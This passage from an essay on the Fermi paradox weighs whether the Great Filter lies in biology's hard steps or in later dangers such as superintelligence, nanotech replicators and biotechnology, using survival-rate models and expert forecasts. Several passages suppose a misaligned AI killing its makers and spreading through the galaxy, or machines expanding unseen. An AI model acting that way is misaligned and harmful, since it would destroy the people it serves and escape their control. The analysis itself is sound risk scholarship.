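Long survival makes this worse, because a civilization that is still alive can change its mind. If a civilization that has turned inward had a one in ten billion chance each year of deciding to expand, about one in ten such civilizations would do so over a billion years. Garrett's 2024 explanation requires almost every civilization to die, while his later one requires almost every civilization to stay unnoticeable for as long as it lives. If AI civilizations last for billions of years, the second condition is at least as hard to meet.

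David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, extended the problem to other galaxies. According to Rambler's *Астрофизик пересмотрел ограничения на число разумных цивилизаций во Вселенной*, a Russian news report on his preprint, he modelled self-spreading technology as an infection that expands in a sphere while the universe itself expands. At a tenth of the speed of light, one source per million galaxies would be enough to fill half the universe by now. At close to the speed of light, one per billion would be enough. If other galaxies produce civilizations at Garrett's rate, a million galaxies have produced about 100 trillion of them. If even one of those 100 trillion released technology that spread at a tenth of the speed of light, we would have only an even chance of living in a region it had not reached.

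Defenders can reply that the civilizations' choices are not independent. Landauer's limit is the same everywhere, so machines that want to compute might all reach the same conclusion about where and when to do it. But they would all have to value computation above everything else, and a machine whose goal was to make paperclips would have no use for a black hole. Natural selection also weakens the reply, since machines that make even a few copies of themselves elsewhere will eventually outnumber those that make none.

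A better defence of this view requires only one civilization to be unusual. If the first machines to spread through the Galaxy were hard to detect and stopped anyone else from spreading visibly, their behaviour alone would explain why we see no other civilizations. They would have to keep to the same policy for billions of years, in millions of separate places. They would also need equipment close enough to each planetary system, presumably including ours, to detect activity there.

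### Looking for machines nearby

The idea that another civilization might have left a probe in the Solar System goes back to 1960, when the radio engineer Ronald Bracewell proposed that civilizations might send probes instead of relying on radio signals. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) concedes that if such probes exist, we would expect to find one here, but points out that much of the Solar System is unexamined. Researchers have begun to search images from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter with AI models that have already detected debris from human missions.

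The orbiter's sharpest images show about half a metre per pixel, so one of Ivliev's ten-kilogram probes might fill a single pixel and look like a rock. It would be even harder to find on an asteroid or under a few centimetres of dust. Ivliev suggests searching the Moon, the asteroids and places where orbits stay stable for very long periods. Finding nothing in careful searches there would be much more direct evidence against quiet probes than finding no waste heat in another survey, because a quiet probe gives off almost none.

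## The view that the great obstacle lies in the past

If life or intelligence hardly ever arises, the sky looks empty because there are no other civilizations. This explanation does not require a technology that destroys nearly every civilization, or machines that stay hidden.

Hanson looked for most of the filter in biology because he thought we understand the evolution of life and intelligence least. He noted that many biologists already expected a large obstacle there, partly because tool use on a human scale has evolved only once on Earth. He also warned that we are tempted to put the obstacle wherever we know least.

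### Five locks and one hour

Some steps towards intelligence have only one chance to succeed, such as a planet forming at a suitable distance from its star. Others, such as a useful combination of mutations, can be tried repeatedly. A hard step is a repeatable step that would take, on average, much longer than the planet stays habitable.

The physicist Brandon Carter introduced this idea in 1983. He noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, he reasoned, we should find ourselves on a younger planet. It would be a strange coincidence if intelligence usually took about as long to evolve as a star lasts. He concluded that it usually takes far longer, so almost no planets produce it in time, and the few that do tend to produce it late.

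Hanson explained the mathematics with locks. Suppose someone has one hour to open five combination locks in order, by trial and error. The first lock has one dial, the second has two, and so on up to five, with ten numbers on each dial, so each lock takes ten times as long on average as the one before. The person opens all five within the hour in only about one attempt in ten thousand. The table shows what happens in those successful attempts.

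| Lock | Usual average time | Average time when all five open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 2 dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |

About 14 minutes are left at the end. The last lock is ten times harder than the fourth, but it takes no longer in the successful attempts, because a hard lock is about equally likely to open in any minute of the hour. Among the successes, every way of dividing the time between the hard locks is about equally likely, so the hardest lock takes no more of it than the others.

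If n hard steps with average times $a_1$ to $a_n$ must fit into a period T, the chance that they all do is roughly

$$P \approx \frac{T^n}{n!\;a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n}$$

On the planets that succeed, each step takes T/(n + 1) on average, and the same average time is left after the last step. The difficulty of the steps affects how many planets succeed but doesn't change these averages.

If there are hard steps, the appearance of life on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable doesn't show that life starts easily, though people often treat it as evidence of this. Even if life took a trillion years to start on an average planet, it would usually have started early on the planets that later produced observers, because the other steps also needed time. A slow step also isn't necessarily a hard one. By Hanson's dates, two billion years passed between the first signs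 of life and the first large complex cells, but this doesn't show that complex cells were the greatest obstacle.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953. A human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous, and the risk of cancer rises as a power of age, as the formula predicts.

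### Hanson's estimate

Hanson searched the fossil record for major innovations separated by roughly similar periods. He counted seven to nine hard steps, including the origin of life, sex, the type of egg that let animals colonize land, and perhaps the capacity for language. A typical step took about 300 million years. He suggested that three things together could account for the whole filter:

- There were about nine hard steps, each with an expected time of about thirty billion years.
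- Only one percent of stars could support these steps.
- Humanity has only about a one percent chance of avoiding both self-destruction and a permanent ban on colonization.

If a step that should take thirty billion years has only 300 million years in which to happen, its chance of success is about one percent. The chance that nine such steps all succeed is one in 10^18, and the other two conditions reduce this to one in 10^22. We would then expect about 0.1 colonizing civilizations among the 10^21 stars in our past universe.

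This shortcut makes success look too unlikely, because the steps only have to finish within the total time, so a quick step can make up for a slow one. For nine steps in five billion years, the formula above gives a chance of about 3 in 10^13. A chance of one in 10^18 would require an expected time of about 120 billion years for each step. Hanson's explanation is compatible with this longer time, since nobody has measured any of these times. But he chose thirty billion years because it would produce a large enough filter, so the number is not evidence that the filter is early.

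The number of steps is easier to check. The time left should be about as long as one step, so we can estimate the number of steps by dividing the time that has passed by the time that remains. Hanson's count implied that Earth would stay habitable for only about another 300 million years. In more recent models, complex life can survive for another 1 to 1.9 billion years. If 4.3 billion years have passed, that suggests between two and four steps. With nine steps, a planet would have only about a 13 percent chance of having at least 1.1 billion years left.

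Evidence from one planet can't settle whether the great obstacle lies in the past. The early appearance of life on Earth implies about twelve unlikely steps in the evolution of intelligence, but Hanson and colleagues settled on a middle estimate of at least six. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, a 2026 paper, finds that our arrival near the end of Earth's habitable period is only weak evidence that intelligence rarely evolves.

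We cannot measure the size of the filter by counting hard steps. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) argues that a longer future for life on Earth would imply fewer hard steps and perhaps more common intelligence. But a single hard step can be arbitrarily improbable, so even one could make intelligence extremely rare.

### Whether the steps were hard

The main evidence that a step was hard is that it seems to have happened only once. Eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, so they are a poor candidate. Life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans each appear to have a single origin. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, offer two other explanations:

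- **Lost lineages.** Plants can use sunlight because an ancestor absorbed a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. Many biologists thought this had happened only once, until they recognized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Biologists know of only three such species. If they had lived and died a billion years ago, we would probably never have found out.
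- **No room for a second attempt.** Once the first oxygen-producing microbes had spread, any newcomer had to compete with them. The oxygen they released also destroyed the conditions in which life had first formed.

Mills and colleagues also explain why humans arrived late. People need more than half of today's oxygen level, and oxygen stabilized at such levels only about 400 million years ago, when 91 percent of Earth's history had passed. Open fires need about 88 percent of today's level. If Earth became suitable for intelligence only recently, humans may have evolved fairly promptly. Carter had assumed that it was suitable all along.

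This is a serious objection, because uniqueness and lateness are the two main reasons for believing in hard steps. But it shows only that the steps could have been easy, and Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the model. An established species can keep out later rivals, but this doesn't explain why none appeared earlier. Large animals have had enough oxygen for hundreds of millions of years, yet as far as we know only one species has built radio telescopes.

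The obstacle might also be geological. If photosynthesis rarely produces an atmosphere as rich in oxygen as Earth's, most planets with life will never have animals, even if animals evolve easily where there is enough oxygen. Astronomers can test this by looking for oxygen on Earth-like planets around other stars. Other researchers still look for the obstacle in biology. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) examines the genetic code and symbolic language, which are close to the two hard steps Carter originally proposed.

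If Mills and colleagues are right and Earth's conditions are common, the early filter is weak. AI, nanotechnology or something else would then have to account for much more of the apparent absence of spacefaring civilizations.

### Why best guesses mislead

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued that we may well be alone, even though nobody knows which steps are improbable. (Drexler also proposed molecular assemblers.) They blamed the apparent paradox on the way people use the Drake equation. Most people multiply a single best guess for each term, which treats every guess as certain.

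Suppose, for example, that a galaxy has a million suitable planets and that intelligence requires two steps. Each step has a probability of either 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000, and scientists have no idea which. The average for each step is about 1 in 20. Multiplying the two averages gives 1 in 400, or 2,500 civilizations, so an empty galaxy seems practically impossible. The table takes into account the uncertainty that this calculation ignores.

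| The two steps | Probability of this case | Expected civilizations | Chance that the galaxy is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both likely | 25% | 10,000 | Practically zero |
| One likely, one unlikely | 50% | 1 | 37% |
| Both unlikely | 25% | 0.0001 | Almost 100% |

Half of 37 percent plus a quarter of 100 percent gives a 43 percent chance that the galaxy is empty. The average is still 2,500 civilizations, but nearly all of them come from the first case.

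Sandberg and colleagues gave a similar example with nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. For a galaxy of 100 billion stars, using the best guess for each factor gives an expected 100 civilizations and a probability of about 4 in 10^44 that the galaxy is empty. When they instead drew the factors at random from the whole range, the galaxy was empty 21 percent of the time.

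They then applied the method to the Drake equation, first by combining values drawn at random from published estimates of each term, and then by using ranges they considered scientifically reasonable.

| Where the values came from | Mean N | Median N | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimates | 53 million | 100 | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% | 38% |

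They argued that the silence should raise these probabilities and that it points to a rare origin of life more than to a short L.

Most of the uncertainty in the second row comes from the origin of life, because small differences in what life needs to begin can change its probability enormously. If life had to begin with one particular chain of 50 RNA units, a random chain would match it about once in 10^30 attempts. If the chain had to be 100 units long, a random chain would match it about once in 10^60 attempts. Nobody knows how long the first useful chain was or how many different chains would have worked.

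Sandberg and colleagues described this ignorance with a bell curve whose standard deviation is 50 powers of ten. With that much uncertainty, an almost lifeless universe seems quite likely, whatever the other terms are. Even when they set all the other terms to the most optimistic published values, they found a 41 percent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy. Moving the middle of the curve up by ten powers of ten changes the result little, but a discovery that narrowed the curve could change it a great deal. For example, if biologists found a second, independent origin of life nearby, the lower half of the curve would be very hard to defend.

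"Alone" here means only that nobody else is detectable now, so earlier civilizations could still have sent out settlers. But in most of the cases in which we are alone in the Galaxy, N is so small that there were probably no earlier civilizations either.

### Whether our own existence counts

Baak and Snoek object that Sandberg and colleagues left out the one civilization we know of. Carter had argued that we can't infer anything from our existence about how easily life arises, since we could only find ourselves on a planet where it did. Baak and Snoek agree with Daniel Whitmire, who rejects this reasoning. If a coin has landed heads twenty times in a row, we should suspect that it is unfair, even though the tosses are over and their result is certain. They argue that our existence likewise makes a theory less credible if, under that theory, even one civilization in the observable universe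 was wildly improbable.

They repeated the calculation and ruled out such theories. The probability that we are alone fell from 26 to 2.4 percent for the observable universe, but only from 48 to 32 percent for the Galaxy.

Their argument is most convincing if the observable universe is all there is. Many cosmologists think the universe extends much further. If it is large enough, even extremely improbable life will arise somewhere, and whoever evolves there will see an empty sky. But even on Baak and Snoek's figures, there is about a one in three chance that we are alone in the Galaxy.

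### Grabby aliens

In 2021, Hanson and his co-authors used hard steps to model what they called grabby civilizations. A grabby civilization expands at a constant speed, visibly changes the regions it takes over, and prevents civilizations like ours from arising there. It stops only where it meets another. It could consist of machines, including an AI that had killed its makers.

The model is meant to explain why humanity seems to have appeared so early. If intelligence requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing it. About 95 percent of stars outlast the Sun, and some last around two thousand times as long, so most civilizations should appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues suggest that grabby civilizations will fill the universe long before most planets around these longer-lived stars could produce intelligence,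 so anyone who finds the universe empty must have evolved early.

The model has three parameters, which they estimated from different evidence:

- **How steeply the birth rate rises.** This depends mainly on the number of hard steps. They used a power of six and considered 3 to 12 plausible.
- **How often grabby civilizations appear.** They assumed that today is a typical date for one to begin, whether or not humanity ever becomes one.
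- **How fast they expand.** Since we see none, they concluded that the speed is probably more than half the speed of light.

The estimate of speed relies on a selection effect. Suppose a grabby civilization starts a billion light years away. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, its light takes a billion years to get here. If the civilization expands at half the speed of light, it arrives a billion years after its light, so observers here would have a long time to see it coming. At 90 percent of light speed, they would have only about 110 million years. Once it arrives, nobody new can evolve here. If grabby civilizations expand very fast, most observers will therefore live in places where the sky still looks empty.

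This also explains why fast machines have not already reached us. They may have reached many other places, but we could only have evolved where they hadn't. Under these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, but they start so rarely that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. We or our descendants might meet a grabby civilization in 200 million to two billion years.

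### Quiet civilizations

Most civilizations may never become grabby because they die young or stay at home. Hanson and colleagues calculated how many of these quiet civilizations there must be for each grabby one before we should expect to find company. With a power of six, the ratio must be:

- more than 1,000 to 1 for one quiet civilization to be active anywhere in the universe at the right time for us to see it
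- more than 10,000 to 1 for one ever to have existed in our Galaxy
- more than ten million to 1 for one to be active in our Galaxy now, if quiet civilizations last a million years

Anyone who expects the Galaxy to have had other inhabitants must therefore think that fewer than one civilization in 10,000 expands, which would be bad news for our prospects. For the Galaxy to have had Garrett's 100 million civilizations, the ratio would have to be about one in a trillion.

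The grabby aliens model does not show that the obstacle is early. In a related model, *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) multiplies the rate at which civilizations reach our stage by the chance that each one expands. An empty sky limits only the product, so either civilizations or expansion could be rare. The grabby aliens model supports an early obstacle only for someone who already thinks that a civilization like ours has a reasonable chance of spreading.

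### Objections to the model

The timing puzzle depends on hard steps, which Mills and colleagues dispute. Because of this dispute, Kipping (2026) left hard steps out of his infection model in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, and he still found that self-spreading technology must be very rare. The rarity of such technology is therefore better supported than the explanation for our early arrival.

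The puzzle also depends on civilizations arising around small, long-lived stars. Planets there may lose their atmospheres or be hit by violent flares, in which case few civilizations will arise on them and humanity is not especially early. Hanson and colleagues reply that life might take other routes, for example on planets covered by oceans. They add that with six hard steps, humanity is still among roughly the first tenth of civilizations even if no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years. But a tenth of all civilizations must be that early, so humanity's position hardly needs aliens to explain it.

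Another doubtful assumption is that expansion is easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that civilizations might spread quietly, in which case the model limits how common they are but not what they look like. Hanson and colleagues accept that we may have overlooked subtle differences in how occupied regions look. If so, we could not infer from the empty sky that civilizations expand quickly, and astronomers might look for faint circular borders around these regions.

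According to *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024), a mostly occupied universe also conflicts with the principle that our surroundings are typical of the universe as a whole. The selection effect is a reason to expect an exception, because observers like us could arise only in unoccupied regions. Searches of distant galaxies could test whether our region is in fact atypical.

### The dangers that would remain

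If the filter is early, we lose one reason to fear AI and molecular nanotechnology, which is the inference that something must be destroying civilizations at about our stage. The direct reasons remain, because they don't depend on how many civilizations the galaxy contains. Whether developers can control a superintelligence's goals depends on how they train it. Whether self-copying weapons would overwhelm a defence depends on chemistry, energy and preparation.

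Surviving a series of unlikely biological steps does not make a species better at handling what it invents. Hanson estimates that the past accounts for 20 of the Great Filter's 22 powers of ten. The remaining two still leave humanity with a 99 percent chance of destroying itself or permanently giving up space colonization.

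## What a yearly risk implies for how long civilizations last

The four views disagree first about how deadly artificial superintelligence or molecular nanotechnology would have to be. A convenient measure is the hazard rate, the probability per year that something destroys a civilization that still exists. If the hazard rate h never changes, the share of civilizations that survive for t years is

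$$S(t) = e^{-ht}$$

Civilizations that face a constant risk h of ending each year last 1/h years on average, and half of them end within about 0.7/h years. At a risk of 1 percent a year, the average lifespan is 100 years, half the civilizations end within 69 years, and one in 22,000 lasts 1,000 years.

### How high the rate would have to be

The dangerous period begins when a civilization acquires the technology and ends when it has spread too far for that technology to stop it. If people build a superintelligence in 2040 and have a self-sustaining settlement on Mars in 2246, as in the earlier example, the period lasts about 200 years. Suppose that a billion civilizations go through such a period and that, on average, only one survives it. Then

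$$e^{-200h} = 10^{-9}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = \frac{\ln 10^9}{200} = \frac{20.7}{200} \approx 0.10$$

Every civilization would face a risk of about 10 percent a year for two centuries. The required rate is lower if spreading takes longer.

| Time needed to spread | Required hazard rate | Average lifespan at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 10% a year | 10 years |
| 1,000 years | 2% a year | 48 years |
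| 10,000 years | 0.2% a year | 480 years |

In each row, the average civilization lasts about a twentieth of the time it needs to spread. The number of civilizations affects the required rate much less. Over 200 years, the required rate is 11.5 percent with ten billion civilizations and 2.3 percent with a hundred.

Since a misaligned AI could follow settlers to a neighbouring planet, the risk might continue until they reached other stars. A ship at one percent of the speed of light would take more than 400 years to reach the star nearest to the Sun, so the second row of the table is more realistic for AI than the first.

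Nuclear weapons have probably never posed a risk close to 10 percent a year. Humanity has lived with them for 81 years, and at that rate its chance of surviving this long would be less than one in 3,000. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only survivors can do the calculation. But anyone who thinks a new technology would pose a yearly risk that high needs a reason to expect it to be far worse than nuclear weapons.

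### Why a short average lifespan is not enough

A much lower hazard rate would explain why radio telescopes have found nothing. At 0.5 percent a year, the average lifetime L is 200 years, and Garrett's formula N = 0.01 L gives two civilizations in the Galaxy at any one time. But his figures imply 100 million civilizations over the Galaxy's history, of which 37 million would last at least 200 years and about 670,000 at least 1,000 years. An L of 200 years can explain the absence of settlers only if spreading takes at least 3,700 years, by which time fewer than one of the 100 million would be expected to survive.

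In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) estimated the longest average lifespan, L, that the Fermi observation allows. They assumed that the Galaxy has a million Earth-like planets and that each produces one technological civilization during the five billion years in which it can support life. A new civilization then appears every 5,000 years on average. If no more than one exists at a time, L can be at most about 5,000 years.

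This limit depends heavily on the assumptions. Rahvar and Rouhani consider anything from 100,000 to ten million Earth-like planets plausible. The limit would be 50,000 years at the low end of that range and 500 years at the high end. If only one planet in a hundred produced a civilization, the limit for a million planets would be 500,000 years. They stress that their figure is an upper bound under optimistic assumptions about life, not a prediction.

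The weakest assumption is that no more than one civilization exists at a time. Rahvar and Rouhani point out that signals from every part of the Galaxy, sent at various times in the past 100,000 years, are reaching Earth now, and they assume that searches would have detected any other civilization. But if searches could have missed a thousand civilizations, as in Crawford's example, the same assumptions allow an L of five million years. Rahvar and Rouhani also accept that civilizations lasting between 5,000 and 100,000 years could coexist without finding one another.

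Even an average lifetime (L) of 5,000 years would not explain the absence of settlers. It implies a yearly risk of 0.02 percent, at which 96 percent of civilizations survive for 200 years and 14 percent survive for 10,000. Rahvar and Rouhani calculate that a ship traveling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach the next Earth-like planet in about 3,000 years, so a typical civilization would have time to make the journey.

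### Sotos's million attackers

The physician John Sotos asked how the hazard rate changes when many people can each end a civilization. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used two quantities. E is the number of actors who have the means to end civilization, and P is the chance per year that any one of them does it. If they act independently and the first attack always succeeds, the chance that the civilization survives for y years is

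$$C(y) = (1-P)^{Ey}$$

When P is small, this is the same as the formula for a constant hazard rate h = EP. Half of all civilizations have ended after about 0.7/(EP) years.

Sotos put E at about two for Earth today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. He expected biotechnology to raise it enormously. Between 2008 and 2015, nearly 1.6 million different author names appeared on papers about genetic techniques, about 180,000 of them on five or more. He imagined a future in which hospitals around the world employ a million people to design viruses for individual cancer patients. If each of them had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending civilization, the hazard rate would be 0.1 percent a year and the half-life about 700 years.

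After 80 half-lives, or 56,000 years, only one civilization in 10^24 would remain. Sotos concluded that a technology of this kind could be the Great Filter, but his conclusion requires that civilizations not spread into space for tens of thousands of years. At his hazard rate, 82 percent of them survive the first 200 years and 37 percent survive the first 1,000. A billion civilizations would be reduced to one after about 20,700 years.

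Sotos argued that biotechnology is likely to come before space settlement, because any species that evolved will have something like genetic diseases and its members will want cures far more than they want to leave their planet. This is a good argument that nearly every civilization would face the danger of biotechnology, but it does not show that they would remain on their home planet long enough for it to destroy them.

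The filter in Sotos's model is much stronger if the number of actors grows. If it grows by 2 percent a year from the same starting point, the half-life falls from 700 years to 135, and only one civilization in a billion survives for 300 years. By then more than 400 million people would have the weapon. Sotos warned that such growth cannot continue for long, since the number of actors would soon exceed any possible population, but it could conceivably last three centuries. A technology that keeps getting cheaper is therefore a more serious candidate for the filter than one that a fixed number of specialists control.

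### The same model with assemblers

Sotos mentioned nanotechnology as another source of cheap weapons that copy themselves, but did not pursue it because he thought it lacked the universal appeal of medicine. The next table applies his formula to assemblers, using illustrative figures rather than his estimates. E is the number of people who could make and release a replicator that destroys the biosphere, and the table assumes each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of doing so.

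| People with the means | Hazard rate | Half-life | Survivors after 200 years, out of a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001% a year | 690,000 years | 999.8 million |
| 1 million | 0.1% a year | 700 years | 820 million |
| 100 million | 10% a year | 7 years | 2 |

Only the risk in the last row would end enough civilizations within 200 years to explain why we see none. Desktop nanofactories could conceivably become common enough for a hundred million people, about one in 80 of those alive today, to own one. A yearly chance of one in a billion that a given person would use the weapon is not absurdly high either. At that rate, about eight people a year would use it if everyone alive had it. However, a nanofactory owner would also need a working design for a replicator, and a factory without safeguards that prevented it from being built.

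If active shields stopped 99 percent of attacks, the hazard rate in the last row would fall from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, and 820 million civilizations would survive instead of two. Sotos accepted that defences can reduce E, but gave several reasons why they might never reduce it to zero. An attacker can switch to a new method when the old one stops working, as hackers do after a software flaw is fixed. If a million different attacks are possible and each takes a year to counter, the danger lasts for a million years. Defenders must also manufacture and distribute each remedy before the attack has spread, and someone has to decide in time to use it.

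These reasons apply only partly to replicators. A vaccine has to match a particular virus, but every replicator needs energy and raw materials and gives off heat. Defenders can watch for those signs without knowing the design in advance. On Freitas's figures, they would have months to respond to inefficient replicators that eat living things, but only hours for those that multiply in the air. Sotos's pessimism is therefore most justified for airborne replicators.

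The assumption that the first attack is always fatal also matters, because a weapon that leaves survivors can destroy a civilization's cities many times without ending the species. Sotos built on a 2013 model by J. Cooper in which ten billion people each have a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a disease that kills about half the population. That implies a thousand releases in the first year, yet Cooper found that humanity would last 8,000 years on average, probably because the number of attackers shrinks along with the population. With 300,000 people left, somebody would release a disease about every 33 years, and at Cooper's assumed growth rate of 2 percent, the population would double again in 35 years.

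Sotos also left out the effects of near misses by assuming a constant hazard rate. A replicator that killed a million people before anyone stopped it would probably lead governments to restrict nanofactories, though it might also inspire imitators.

Sotos noted that his model could apply to civilizations of machines, which might die in epidemics of malicious software. He thought they might be easier to destroy than living things because designed software is probably less varied. This could help explain why AIs that outlive their makers have not filled the Galaxy. But the malware would have to destroy nearly all of the machines before they spread, including any that had disconnected from the rest.

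A yearly rate describes the danger from superintelligence less well, because that danger may be closer to a one-time risk than to one that recurs every year. Only a few companies or governments may be able to build the first superintelligence, and the outcome may depend on whether they get its goals right when they build it.

### Seventy crises in a row

A civilization might also face many separate dangers, none of them especially deadly. Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, calculated that a civilization that must survive about 70 independent crises, each with even odds, has less than a one in 10^21 chance of reaching the stars. The observable universe has roughly 10^21 rocky planets, so those odds would be enough to leave it without any civilization that reaches the stars. About 30 such crises would reduce a billion civilizations to one.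 That is one crisis every seven years over 200 years, or one every three centuries over 10,000 years.

Lacki doubted that history works this way. Unlike evolution, a civilization has goals and can see some crises coming. Many crises may involve similar problems, such as scarcity, so a society that solves one is better prepared for the next. Some may not be inevitable, and he suggested that the nuclear standoff of the Cold War need not have happened even on Earth. He also compared societies to life, which seems fragile in theory but has survived on Earth for billions of years.

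His most important point is that the crises are similar, because this means some civilizations could be good at surviving all of them. Suppose that 99.9 percent of a billion civilizations have a 50 percent chance of surviving each of 30 crises, and the other 0.1 percent have a 95 percent chance. About one civilization from the larger group would survive all 30, compared with more than 200,000 from the smaller group.

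A filter needs a high hazard rate in almost every civilization, and a high average is not enough. If nearly all civilizations face a risk of 20 percent a year, but one in a thousand has reduced it to 1 percent, then 135,000 out of a billion survive for 200 years. Variation between civilizations therefore makes it more likely that some survive. Sotos argued that variation in P makes survival less likely, so that his gloomy results were a best case. This is true of variation between people in one civilization, since a single person determined to destroy everything is enough to end it.

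### What forecasters have estimated

Several groups have estimated the danger to humanity, though no forecast covers civilizations in general. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at an Oxford conference how likely various disasters were before 2100. The median estimates for human extinction were 5 percent from superintelligent AI, 5 percent from molecular nanotechnology weapons, 0.5 percent from a nanotechnology accident, and 19 percent from all causes together.

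The participants gave nanotechnology weapons a 25 percent chance of killing at least a million people, a 10 percent chance of killing at least a billion, and a 5 percent chance of causing extinction. For AI, the estimates for a billion deaths and for extinction were both 5 percent, which suggests that they expected few survivors if AI killed on that scale. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat the results with caution. They had left out people who gave no answer, some of whom may have meant zero.

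In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at about one in ten over the next 100 years. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, he had no separate figure for nanotechnology. He grouped it with four other dangers, such as permanent dystopias and hostile aliens, and gave the group a combined chance of about one in 50. Ord thought each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Even that range is too confident, according to the commentary. It is also unclear whether his figure for AI includes misuse and war.

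The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports on a 2022 tournament between experts on existential risks and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median expert gave humanity a 6 percent chance of extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 1 percent. For AI alone, the figures were 3 percent and 0.38 percent. The main risk questions covered AI, nuclear weapons and disease, but not nanotechnology.

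The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and described the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried participants gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 percent. The next table spreads each estimate evenly over the years it covers.

| Source | Danger | Stated chance | Average rate per year |
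|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey | Superintelligent AI | 5% by 2100 | 0.06% |
| Oxford survey | Nanotechnology weapons | 5% by 2100 | 0.06% |
| Oxford survey | Nanotechnology accident | 0.5% by 2100 | 0.005% |
| Ord | Misaligned AI | 10% in 100 years | 0.1% |
| Ord | Nanotechnology and four other dangers | 2% in 100 years | 0.02% |
| Tournament experts | AI | 3% by 2100 | 0.04% |
| Tournament superforecasters | AI | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% |
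| Worried participants | AI | 20% by 2100 | 0.3% |
| Sceptical participants | AI | 0.12% by 2100 | 0.002% |

Even the highest of these rates is only about a thirtieth of the 10 percent a year needed to explain an empty sky if spreading took 200 years. That highest rate would be enough if spreading took 10,000 years and the risk never fell. A one-time risk when the first superintelligence appears would also be too small. A civilization would have to face a 20 percent risk 93 times in a row, or a 5 percent risk about 400 times, before its chance of survival fell to one in a billion.

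The numbers are not very reliable. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasters had not seen AI's rapid progress since then. About 42 percent of its experts, but only 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. In a separate survey of the public, people gave estimates about a million times lower when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought this effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of argument, with rewards for being persuasive, hardly changed either side's views.

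Some of the estimates also include the chance that nobody will build the technology by 2100. This matters especially for nanotechnology, since no laboratory is close to building an assembler. For example, a 5 percent chance of extinction could mean that assemblers have a 10 percent chance of existing by then and a 50 percent chance of killing everyone if they do. In the tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk from AI when asked to assume that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070, but it was still a few percent at most.

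AI could be the filter even if forecasters give low estimates of doom. A forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of doom might think that each civilization has a 10 percent chance of dying, in which case 900 million out of a billion survive. Or she might be unsure how dangerous AI is to civilizations in general. She might think there is a 10 percent chance that superintelligence is practically impossible to control, so that almost every civilization dies, and a 90 percent chance that it is fairly safe. In the second case, she thinks AI is unlikely to be the filter but could be.

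### Whether the danger would pass

All these calculations give less support to a late filter if the yearly risk falls over time. Bostrom expected the risk from nanotechnology to fall once effective shields existed. He suggested that until then a coalition of states could limit access to assemblers, by force if necessary. He wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology because it could speed up work on the shields and so shorten the dangerous period. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

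Suppose that the hazard rate starts at $h_0$ and falls by half every H years. The share of civilizations that survive forever is then

$$S(\infty) = e^{-h_0 H/\ln 2}$$

If the risk starts at 10 percent a year and halves every 20 years, 5.6 percent of civilizations survive forever, or 56 million out of a billion. For only one to survive, the starting risk would have to be high enough to kill about half of them in the first year. A brief period of danger can therefore act as a filter only if it kills most civilizations almost immediately.

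New dangers might instead replace the old ones. A civilization that learned to stop replicators might then invent something worse, so its total risk would stay high even though it had solved each problem in turn. Lacki's series of crises and Sotos's million different attacks are both examples of this pattern. Such a pattern would work as a filter over 200 years only if new dangers arrived very quickly or most of them were extremely deadly.

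In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad is unconvinced by the main reasons for expecting the danger to pass soon. One is that humanity will grow wiser, but he sees little evidence that it will do so quickly enough. Another is that people will settle other planets, which would protect them against asteroids much better than against AI or engineered diseases. A third is that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the gravest risks come from new technology, not from consumption that a rich society might choose to cut back.

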